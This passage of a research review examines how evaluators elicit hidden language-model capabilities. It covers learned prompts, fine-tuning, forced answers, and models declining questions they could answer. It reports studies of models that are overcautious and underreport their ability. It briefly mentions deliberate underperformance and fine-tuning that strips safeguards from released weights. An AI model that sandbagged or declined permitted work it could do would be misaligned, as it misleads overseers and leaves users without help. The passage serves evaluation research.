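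The elicitation standard also needs a limit, because almost any output can be produced with the right prompt. A model told to reply "102" to every question will get 17 × 6 right even if it can't multiply. Philosophers have often analysed ability as what a person would achieve if they tried. Similarly, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. We can check whether it is attempting the task by changing the input. The answer should change if the problem changes, but not if only the wording does. The model told to reply "102" fails this check because it would give the same answer to 18 × 6.

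On this view, "Unknown" differs from a wrong answer because a model that declines hasn't attempted the question, so its reply is little evidence of whether it could have answered. Similarly, training a model to refuse harmful requests may make it attempt them less often without making it less able to carry them out. But if evaluators ignored every question a model declined, a model that attempted only the easiest tenth of the questions would look excellent, so evaluators also need to report how many questions they left out.

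Decoding is the most lenient standard for crediting a model with a capability. The probe in *To See or To Please* detected that an image was blank, but this does not show that a model's states contained the answer to the question when there was a picture, or that the model used the signal to produce its response. Even information that guides one response may not be usable for another. GY, for example, could name a patch's position but could not deliberately name the opposite one.

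### Elicitation in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators often want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. An attacker won't give up after one bad answer, so a test of ordinary use could miss what the model can do. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which is any change to the prompt, scoring or training meant to bring out an ability the model already has.

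The simplest method is a better prompt, which might explain the task more clearly or specify the form of the answer. Evaluators can also put several solved examples before the question, so that the model can infer what kind of answer they want. Or they can let the model use more computation to answer, by reasoning in steps, using tools or making many attempts. Xia and colleagues retried items that models had failed, without giving a hint. Asking the models to think step by step produced the missing word on 31 percentage points more of the English items than a plain retry did, but on only 6 points more of the Chinese items.

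A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and a 95% chance in three thousand. That may be a usable ability if a program can check the answers, as with computer code, but it is nearly useless if nobody can check them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore separates tasks on which success is practically impossible from those a model solves reliably, with a range of uncertain success in between.

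Fine-tuning goes further than prompting because it changes the model itself, by continuing its training on examples of the task. Evaluators have good reason to include it. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that anyone who obtains a model's parameters can easily use fine-tuning to remove its safeguards. They also warn that someone may discover a better technique after the model's release. In one case they cite, tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

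Elicitation is also one way to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. This differs from the blindsight case because the model could have given a better answer in the ordinary way but withheld it.

Shah and colleagues say that evaluators should look for the score a model could likely reach with enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". What counts as a capability then depends on the adversary. The same model might count as dangerous in the hands of a government with its own researchers but not in those of an amateur using a chat interface. They acknowledge that a score can always be improved further, so there is no obvious place to stop. Evaluators could try to put in more effort than any attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too cautious and a poor use of resources, and they leave open how much effort is appropriate.

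They use a looser standard for misalignment, by which they mean a model knowingly causing harm that its developers did not intend. Under this standard, a model can count as "knowing" something it can't put into words, if a probe could predict it from the model's internal states. The standards differ because misuse depends on what an attacker can get out of the model, while misalignment can involve any information that could have shaped the model's behaviour, even if no prompt would make the model state it.

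### Measuring how far away an ability is

Instead of deciding whether elicitation has gone too far, an evaluator could measure how much of it an ability needs. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a way to do this with learned prompts. A normal prompt reaches the model as one list of numbers per token. For a learned prompt, the evaluator inserts extra lists that need not correspond to any real words, and adjusts them by training until the model does the task as well as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The distance to the ability is the smallest number of learned tokens that brings the error down to a chosen level:

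C = min { n : L(n) ≤ T }

Here n is the number of learned tokens, L(n) is the error the model reaches with them, and T is the chosen level. When no level is an obvious choice, Nordby looks for the point beyond which more tokens hardly reduce the error. The table shows the error for a model with 160 million parameters, where zero is perfect prediction.

| Learned tokens | Repeat a one-token string | Repeat a nine-token string | Find a path on a grid | Predict chess moves |
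|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 16.3 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 4.04 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 1.01 |

Repetition took little prompting, as one would expect of a model trained to continue patterns, but chess took much more. The error was still falling slightly when the prompt reached 1,024 tokens, where it was 0.91, and even then the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model may have had no real chess ability, only parts that a long prompt could adapt to produce text that looked like a game record.

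Nordby also tested whether a learned prompt could undo post-training. A chat model was slightly worse than its base model at predicting ordinary text. When each model was given a learned prompt of 64 tokens, the gap shrank by about two thirds. This suggests that chat training had left most of the original ability in place.

These models were very small, and the largest had about 1.1 billion parameters. Most training runs also ended before the prompts had stopped improving, which may be why 64 tokens did slightly worse than 16 on the grid task. A large measured distance can therefore mean either that the ability is far away or that the search for a prompt was poor.

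### Does training reveal an ability or create it?

Nordby prefers learned prompts to fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and may add abilities it did not have. Learned prompts leave the parameters unchanged, but a long one could still carry some knowledge of chess into the model. For the 160-million-parameter model, a prompt of 1,024 learned tokens contains nearly 800,000 numbers, and Nordby trained the chess prompts on about 28 million tokens of games.

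The objection is stronger for fine-tuning. If a model fails a test but passes after training on a thousand examples, the training may have revealed an ability or created one. Cowey's monkeys, which became more sensitive over months of testing, raise a similar question. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts an ability as latent if prompting or a direct change to the internal states brings it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training. This distinction is clear but too strict, because a few training examples may teach a model only how to format its answer.

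Firestone's own evidence shows how easily being able to learn a task can be confused with already being able to do it. Image classifiers often relied on texture, labelling a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture didn't help to distinguish the categories, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could have used shape all along but had no need to. But these networks were trained on a whole new set of images, so the result shows that they could learn to classify by shape, which is weaker than showing that they already could.

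Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprised it is by the correct answer, measured in bits. They add up these amounts and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

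EDL = Σ_i ℓ_i − n × L_final

Here ℓ_i is the model's surprise at the answer to example i, n is the number of examples, and L_final is the average surprise at new examples after training. On yes/no questions, a model that is guessing has one bit of surprise per question. Suppose that training two models on 1,000 examples each brings this down to 0.1 bits. If the first model's surprise drops all at once after ten examples, its total is 109 bits, and subtracting n × L_final, which is 100 bits, leaves 9. If the second model's surprise falls steadily across all 1,000 examples, its total is about 550 bits, which leaves 450. The second model has absorbed about fifty times as much from its training, although both start at chance and end with the same score.

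A small amount suggests that the examples mainly showed the model which of its existing abilities to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer the evaluator wants. But a model can also learn a simple new rule from very few examples, so a small amount doesn't prove that it already had the ability. The result also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should use the same one. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and simplified models of learning, and leave the tests on real language models to a separate paper.

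Several controls can help separate the two explanations. Evaluators can test the trained model on questions that depend on facts missing from the training examples. They can also train another copy of the model on the training questions with randomly assigned answers. If that copy's score on new questions also rises, the examples can't have supplied the knowledge, and the gain probably comes from the answer format or a greater willingness to answer. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, so that learning the format doesn't look like learning the task. Giving the same training to a model known to lack the relevant knowledge would also help, since an equal improvement there would suggest that the training created the ability.

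Prompts need controls as well. Xia and colleagues gave models 20 more attempts at the English words they had failed to produce, with no hint, and the models found 11.2% of them. Without that comparison, these successes would have been attributed to the first-letter hint. The researchers also gave models the first letters of invented words, and the models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases, so the letter alone was not enough to build an answer. But a model could still have searched among real words for one that fit both the letter and the definition, and these controls can't distinguish that from retrieving a word it had already linked to the definition.

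## Models that decline questions they can answer

Removing "Unknown" from a language model's permitted answers is the closest equivalent of telling a blindsight patient to guess. Ling and colleagues gave three models the same 1,000 logic problems with and without that option. Each problem stated some facts and a conclusion that was either true or false. Half came from FLD, whose computer-generated problems need up to 20 steps of deduction, and half from FOLIO, whose problems are shorter and closer to ordinary English. When "Unknown" was available, accuracy was 19.8 percentage points lower on average, and 34.5% of replies were "Unknown". The researchers call this abstention inflation.

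| Model and problem set | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with "Unknown" | Replied "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

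(A partner company hosted the models on its own servers, where they performed very differently from the public versions, so the figures may not apply to the models most people use.)

The effect was stable. When the researchers repeated the declined problems three more times, the models replied "Unknown" all three times on 66% of them, compared with about 8% expected if the replies were independent. Moving the "Unknown" option changed the rate of declining by at most 4.1 points. Models declined more often when a problem needed more steps, but the rate could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps. But on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model declined more than 7.4% of any set.

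### What the extra option meant

Ling and colleagues argue that the presence of an extra option causes the effect, regardless of its content. When they replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate stayed within 6.2 points of the original. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". But the researchers changed only the label. The instruction still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined given the facts, and the odd word was the only label left for "undetermined". The result therefore shows that models can work out what a strange label is for, but not that any third option would have had the same effect.

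Both sets of logic problems include some that the given facts don't settle, so "Unknown" was sometimes the correct answer. These problems serve as blank trials. The models answered "Unknown" to 85.1% of them and to 34.5% of the answerable ones. Counting "Unknown" as a yes gives a d' of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3, which means the models distinguished the two kinds of problem fairly well but were biased towards "Unknown". Four-option questions may have been hardly affected because "undetermined" is not a natural answer to a question about medicine.

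When the researchers asked the models why they had declined, the models cited insufficient facts, rather than their own ability, in 94.6% to 100% of cases. "Undetermined" means that the facts are insufficient, so the models were mostly repeating their first answer. They were wrong, since every problem could be solved. Ling and colleagues interpret the explanations as the models denying an ability they have, but the explanations are little evidence of what the models could do.

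### How many declined problems could the models solve?

When Ling and colleagues reran the declined problems without "Unknown", some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Suppose that a model can solve a share α of these problems and guesses on the rest. It will be right on all of the first group and half of the second, so its accuracy P is

P = α + (1 − α) / 2, which gives α = 2P − 1

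The models got 66.1% right, so α, the solvable share, is about 32%. For individual models and problem sets, accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, which puts α between 5% and 67%. GPT-5.4-nano scored lowest on FLD, where it had declined most often, and its 52.5% was not reliably better than guessing.

The figure of 32% may be too high, because the rerun gave the models help that the first run without "Unknown" did not. Besides removing the option, it supplied the model's earlier reply, a statement that the problem could be "reasoned out", an instruction to avoid mistakes and a second attempt. If the models had merely guessed in the first run on the problems they declined when "Unknown" was available, adding the option would have lowered accuracy by half a point for each point of abstention, or about 17 points. The actual loss was 19.8 points. Assuming that their other answers stayed equally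 accurate, the models had got about 57% of the declined problems right in the first run, which puts α at only 15%. On that estimate, most of the fall in accuracy came from the loss of lucky guesses.

The formula also assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, but a model with weak evidence about every problem could get the same score. Repeating the test without the "Unknown" option would help to show which is the case, but the researchers repeated only the test that included it.

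In one FLD problem, GPT-5.4-nano followed a chain of five facts to the right answer when it had to choose true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option led it to stop short of reasoning it could do, at a link in the chain that other facts implied but none stated directly.

In one FOLIO problem, the facts imply that Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, and the conclusion to be judged is that he is an iPhone. The conclusion is false if he can't be both a human and a phone. When GPT-5.4-nano had the option to decline, it did so, noting only that nothing proved Jack was an iPhone. Without that option, it correctly answered "False". But a model could also give that answer just because it found no proof that Jack is an iPhone.

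Ling and colleagues count the FOLIO example as reasoning that reached the right answer. More generally, they say the reasoning text preserves the correct answer even when the model declines. They used a small classifier to judge which answer each text supported. For declined problems, 40.6% of the texts supported the right answer and 37.4% the opposite one, a difference that chance could easily produce. In their appendix, they accept that this evidence does not establish the claim and rely on the forced answers instead.

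### Forced answers in other tests

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer. They then let it decline and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and answered 30.0% of the full set correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, only slightly higher than when it had to answer them all. If it was equally accurate on those questions in both runs, it had got about 60% of the declined ones right when it had to answer.

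*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used short-answer questions, which a blind guess would rarely get right. Under one instruction, the small open model OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions, but it got 32% of those right when it had to answer.

The clearest evidence that models can decline the questions they are less able to answer comes from Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. They trained models to answer questions from documents found by a search. They rewarded a model for a correct answer if the documents were sufficient, and for replying "unknown" if they were not. When they later had Qwen3-8B answer every question, it got 10.94% right on those it had declined and 53.84% on the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 12.89% and 47.72%.

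The chance of guessing correctly, g, differs across these results, so to make them comparable we use α = (P − g) / (1 − g). For written answers, g is assumed to be zero. An asterisk in the table marks figures estimated from overall totals.

| Test | Type of question | Correct on declined questions | Estimated share the model could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, rerun | True or false | 66% | 32% |
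| Ling and colleagues, first run | True or false | 57%* | 15%* |
| Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o | Four options | 60%* | 46%* |
| Moon, OLMo 3 7B | Short written answer | 32% | 32% |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Short written answer | 11% | 11% |

The estimate for GPT-4o is probably too high, since some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. For example, one question about a scientific award offered "Golden Gate" as a possible winner. If GPT-4o could rule out one option per question, the estimate falls to about 39%. The models and questions differ too much to rank the models using the table. But in every test, the models could answer some, though not most, of the questions they declined.

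### Does confidence decide when a model declines?

Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer before it had the option to decline. This confidence predicted which questions it later declined far better than the questions' difficulty or subject matter did. Each extra ten percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, which is a fairly strict criterion, under a prompt with the instruction that it was better to be "safe than sorry".

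GPT-4o's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones well, with an area under the curve of 0.90, but its decisions about whether to answer used only part of this information. By the standard signal detection formulas, it should have got about 94% right if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, compared with the 69% it got right on the questions it chose to answer.

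To test whether confidence causes a model to answer, the researchers altered the internal states of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference between its states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it responded to new ones. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These totals imply that Gemma got about half of the additional questions it answered right, twice the rate expected from guessing among four options.

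The experiment shows that researchers can make a model more willing to answer without giving it new knowledge, but they may have changed more than its confidence. They defined a high-confidence question as one where the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than the option to decline, so the pattern they added may partly represent a readiness to answer rather than confidence that the answer is right.

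### What prompts, training and temperature change

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied refusals of harmful requests, where a model declines because it should not answer rather than because it doesn't know the answer. They gave 13 models different system prompts, which are standing instructions from a developer. They treated a harmful request as the signal and a refusal as saying yes, so a higher criterion means a model refuses less readily. The average criterion was 0.55 when the prompt encouraged direct answers and 0.30 when it encouraged refusal, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. Changes in sensitivity were smaller and less consistent.

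The change in criterion had a modest effect. At a d' of 2.3, it would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 72% to 80%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The evidence is also limited for the three most advanced models, which the researchers tested on only 28 to 30 requests.

Models can also be too reluctant to act. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) described a situation and a tool to models and asked whether using the tool would be wise. A humidifier, for example, helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. The researchers used a fixed rule to calculate how much each action would help, so they could compare every model's criterion on the same scale. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 said yes less often than they should have.

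Some of that apparent caution was only a preference for the word "No". The researchers also asked 16 models the reverse question, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four had nearly neutral criteria but a strong tendency to answer "No", while the other twelve were still cautious.

A single accuracy score can hide such differences. On a test of when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues shifted a model's criterion by altering its internal states, or by training it to imitate an altered copy of itself. The training did not significantly change sensitivity. It raised accuracy in models that had been too cautious and lowered it in models that had been too ready to act, so making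 a model more ready to act does not always bring out more ability.

Ordinary post-training has a less uniform effect. Ling and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma at four sizes. Accuracy rose after post-training at every size. The two smaller models also declined more often, while the two larger ones declined about as often as their base versions.

Temperature is harder to classify. Raising it made Cacioli's models less accurate, shifted their criterion, and improved the separation between right and wrong answers, raising the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15. The higher temperature spread out the probabilities of their answers, which made mistakes easier to spot without adding knowledge. Ling and colleagues found that temperature had only a small effect on abstention, increasing the rate of "Unknown" by at most 7.4 points.

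### Following a stated scoring rule

If a model declines because it is cautious, an evaluator might try to control how cautious it is. Moon tested a rule under which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t. A model that follows the rule should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, so it should decline more often as t rises.

The twelve small models in the main test did not do this. How often they declined depended on how the prompt invited them to decline, and hardly at all on what declining was worth. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to decline more often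 as t rises.

Models' poor knowledge of their own abilities can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to submit it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring t) to 1 (following the rule exactly). Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but changing t still had little effect on whether they answered ordinary questions.

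Moon then applied the rule to the models' answers instead of asking the models to apply it. Each model judged whether its own answer was correct, a program converted that judgement into a probability, and the answer counted only if the probability was above t. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy. With the "I abstain" instruction, the models answered 7% with 82% accuracy, so they had declined many questions that were worth answering. But the conversion must be fitted to suitable data. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less well-known subjects, the method scored worse at t = 0.75 than never answering.

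Larger models can have the opposite problem and answer questions they should decline. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a correct one and get 0 for declining. With a penalty of λ points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 99% for a penalty of 100. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Removing the option to decline would reveal almost no hidden ability in such models, because they rarely decline.

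### When "I don't know" is accurate

A reply of "I don't know" is an accurate report of ability if the model does no better than guessing when it has to answer. GPT-5.4-nano came close to this on FLD. Park and colleagues' models came fairly close too, and they had two advantages. They could check whether the documents contained the answer, and their training had rewarded them both for answering and for declining when appropriate.

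Even that training could make a model too cautious. Park and colleagues added irrelevant documents to some of the training examples that contained enough information to answer, so that the model would learn to find an answer among distractions. Without these examples, the model declined too many answerable questions during training, and its accuracy was 2.6 points lower in the final test, where it had to answer every question. The excess caution had reduced what the model learned, so removing the option to decline could not restore the lost accuracy.

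"I don't know" understates a model's ability if the model does better than chance when asked again. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The model declined 19.5% of the puzzles. The researchers then asked it those puzzles again, up to 64 times each, until it gave an answer. The share it declined fell to 0.5%, and the share it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it solved about four in five of the puzzles it had first declined. Each puzzle had at least 32 possible solutions, so luck explains little of the gain, although the repeated attempts also gave the model more computation.

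Declining a question the model could answer can still be the right decision. In another experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a model on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. The copy trained without a penalty got 88.6% right and almost never declined. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined 34.4% of the problems and got about 63% right. If the two copies were otherwise equally able, the second could have solved about three quarters of the problems it declined. But with a penalty of 10, answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 91%. The second copy was therefore right to decline a problem it had a 75% chance of solving, although counting only its correct answers would put its ability at 63% instead of 89%.

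## Answers that models recognise but do not produce

A model that gives a wrong answer may still be able to recognise the right one. People often can't recall a name that they would immediately recognise in a list, so psychologists test both production, where the subject gives the answer unaided, and recognition, where the subject picks it from options or judges whether a proposed answer is right. Removing "Unknown" can't reveal what a model would only recognise, because the model already gives a wrong answer rather than "Unknown".

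### Facts that models store but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but couldn't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, used a language model to write ten questions about each, and asked 13 models every question eight times.

One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed a Scottish group called Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had stored this fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name and either had it continue the text or asked it a question about the bassist. To test recall, they asked questions without the text. The answer to two direct questions, worded differently, was the bassist, and the answer to two reversed questions was the group.

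A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of the two tasks with the text. It counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four recall questions. In the table, "thinking" means the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
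| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Larger Gemma 3 models had encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled, even with thinking, rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest.

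Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones without thinking, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. In the strongest models, most errors on obscure facts now seem to be failures to recall them, although researchers have usually attributed such errors to models not storing the facts.

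### One success or four

Calderon and colleagues deliberately defined knowing a fact more strictly than encoding it. They reason that a single successful reproduction is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is asked. But this guarantees a gap between the two figures, even if all the tasks are equally hard. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%.

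Results on two wordings of the same question are probably correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but it matters. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% on the direct questions and 74% on the reversed ones, but only about 65% on both. If only the direct questions counted, the share of encoded facts that it couldn't recall would fall from about 35% to 17%. That 17% is a real gap, because the direct questions have the same answers as the tasks with the Wikipedia text.

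That text is about a hundred words long and may narrow the possible answers as well as help the model recall the fact. Guessing is a less likely explanation for figures as high as 98%, because the researchers selected facts that a reader shouldn't be able to guess from the text and turned thinking off for these tasks. The model has the fact by the elicitation standard, since a suitable prompt brings it out, but a user who doesn't already have the Wikipedia page can't supply that prompt.

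### Reversed questions

Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. One explanation is that they learn the link in only one direction. To test this, Calderon and colleagues gave the direct and reversed questions four answer options each. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that the models learn the link in both directions and fail only at recalling it.

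But recognising an answer may not require a link in both directions. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, a model can check it by working forwards from the band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned. The options can also help a model guess. One question asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of its three wrong options was "Friends Again", which the question itself rules out. Still, the result shows that the model has information it can use to settle the reversed question, so a wrong answer to the open question doesn't mean it lacks that information.

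### Recall with thinking

Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall without it, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The size of the gain is surprising because these simple facts need no chain of deduction.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. For example, Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands, so Oasis probably played its first show there. Or thinking might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

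Greater variety can't be the main reason, because the models trained to think also became more consistent, more often giving the right answer in most or all of the eight attempts. (When the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, were told to reason in steps, they got more facts right at least once but fewer right consistently.) Inference is harder to rule out because it would also work better for encoded facts, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably lacks the related facts too. The researchers prefer retrieval as the simpler explanation for such simple facts.

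Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking let models answer simple factual questions that they otherwise had practically no chance of getting right. But when a model made up facts while it was thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. Even when a model thinks by default, an evaluator who tests only the default setting may miss some of what it can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes four reasoning models that recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming.

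### Words that won't come

To infer that a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues looked at what it did when given a long text. Xia and colleagues gave a much smaller hint. They showed six open models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for each word 21 times, taking the most probable answer once and sampling randomly the other 20 times. They counted a word as a failure only if none of the attempts produced an acceptable answer. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. Some of these words were merely unlikely rather than out of reach, since a word with a 10% chance of appearing on each draw would still be missing from all 20 samples 12% of the time.

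For each failure, the researchers then had the model choose the word from four options, testing it four times so that the right answer appeared once in each position. They counted the word as recognised if the model was right at least three times, and as unrecognised if it was right at most once. Recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. About 24% of the failures would have counted as recognised by chance, but 89% of the English ones and 78% of the Chinese ones did. People seem to do much worse. In a study by Norman and colleagues, people who couldn't recall the answer to a general-knowledge question picked it from four options only 33.7% of the time, though that study used different questions.

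In the last step, the researchers repeated the original prompt and added the missing word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese. For comparison, they tested the same words with no hint and with a wrong first letter. The table shows how often the missing word appeared in 20 new attempts.

| Hint | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
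| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct letter added about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, and every model improved in both languages. Qwen2.5-72B's switch from "isolationism" to "unilateralism" is an unusually clear example.

The gain does not seem to come from ambiguous definitions, where the letter would merely tell the model which of two fitting words the researchers had in mind. Three annotators checked the English failures by hand and agreed by majority that 330 of them had only one possible answer, and for those words the gain was still 50.5 points.

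The hint also worked on many words that the models had *not* recognised. In English, models given the correct letter produced 49% of the unrecognised words and 63% of the recognised ones. The unrecognised group was small, but a model can evidently fail a four-option test on a word and still produce it when given one letter. Recognition was therefore only a rough guide to which words the models could produce with the hint.

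### Choosing the right word without knowing it

A model could pass the four-option test by working out which option fits the definition best. To see how often this might happen, Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with the most plausible wrong word they could find. Models consistently chose the replacement for 28% to 41% of the definitions, depending on the model and language. They chose the correct word, when it was available, 48 to 61 percentage points more often. Much of the recognition therefore depended on the correct word being there, but a substantial part could have come from choosing the best option on the list.

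The researchers also made the test harder. They first replaced all three wrong options with the words whose definitions overlapped most with the definition shown. For four of the models, they then also required the model to define the word when it saw it. The table gives the number of failures where the model recognised the word for each failure where it did not.

| Test of recognition | English | Chinese |
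|---|---|---|
| Original options | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| Harder wrong options | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Harder options, and the model must define the word | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| The same, but failing either part counts as not recognising the word | 1.7 | 0.65 |

(The last two rows cover only the four models, for which the original ratios were 10.0 and 4.3.)

The ratio of 11.2 to 1 therefore depends heavily on the choice of test. In English, recognised failures remained the larger group under every version, but in Chinese the strictest count reversed the result. The definition test was probably too strict for Llama-3.1-8B in Chinese, since the model failed it on 22% of the words it could name without help. Even so, the original ratio is not a reliable measure of the share of a model's errors that hide real knowledge.

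### Retrieval or search

The first-letter test avoids these problems because the model has to produce the word itself. But the letter may only narrow a search among real words, rather than help the model recall a word it already links to the definition. That would also explain why models do worse when given a wrong letter, which would exclude the right word.

Xia and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving models the first letter of a plausible wrong word instead. The models produced that wrong word for 14% to 21% of the English definitions. When given the first letter of the correct word, they produced the correct word for 53% to 73% of the same definitions. This difference isn't decisive, because the wrong words usually fitted the definitions less well, so a search would have passed them over. When Xia and colleagues kept only wrong words that fitted as well as the right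 one, the English models still produced the right word more often (61.8% against 32.9%), but that comparison rests on 44 definitions, and the difference disappeared in Chinese.

If the first letter helped only by narrowing the search, it should help more when few words begin with it. Models produced English words with the rarest first letters 65% of the time and those with the most common first letters 56% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

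In English, there is some evidence that the models retrieve the word, but they may instead search among stored words. A search would still require the model to have the word stored and to judge that it fits the definition. However, it would mean that the model works out the link between definition and word during the search, rather than having already stored that link but being unable to access it.

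Giving models the first letter or digit of an answer had almost no effect outside vocabulary. The researchers tried this with 120 capital cities, 90 chemical elements and 90 multiplications of two-digit numbers. Four models produced 2.0% of the answers they had previously recognised but not produced when given the correct first letter or digit, compared with 1.3% when given a wrong one. Yet Qwen2.5-72B recognised 100 of the 101 answers it couldn't produce, as measured by the four-option test. For a multiplication, a model can pass the four-option test without knowing the answer, by estimating the size of the product or checking its last digit.

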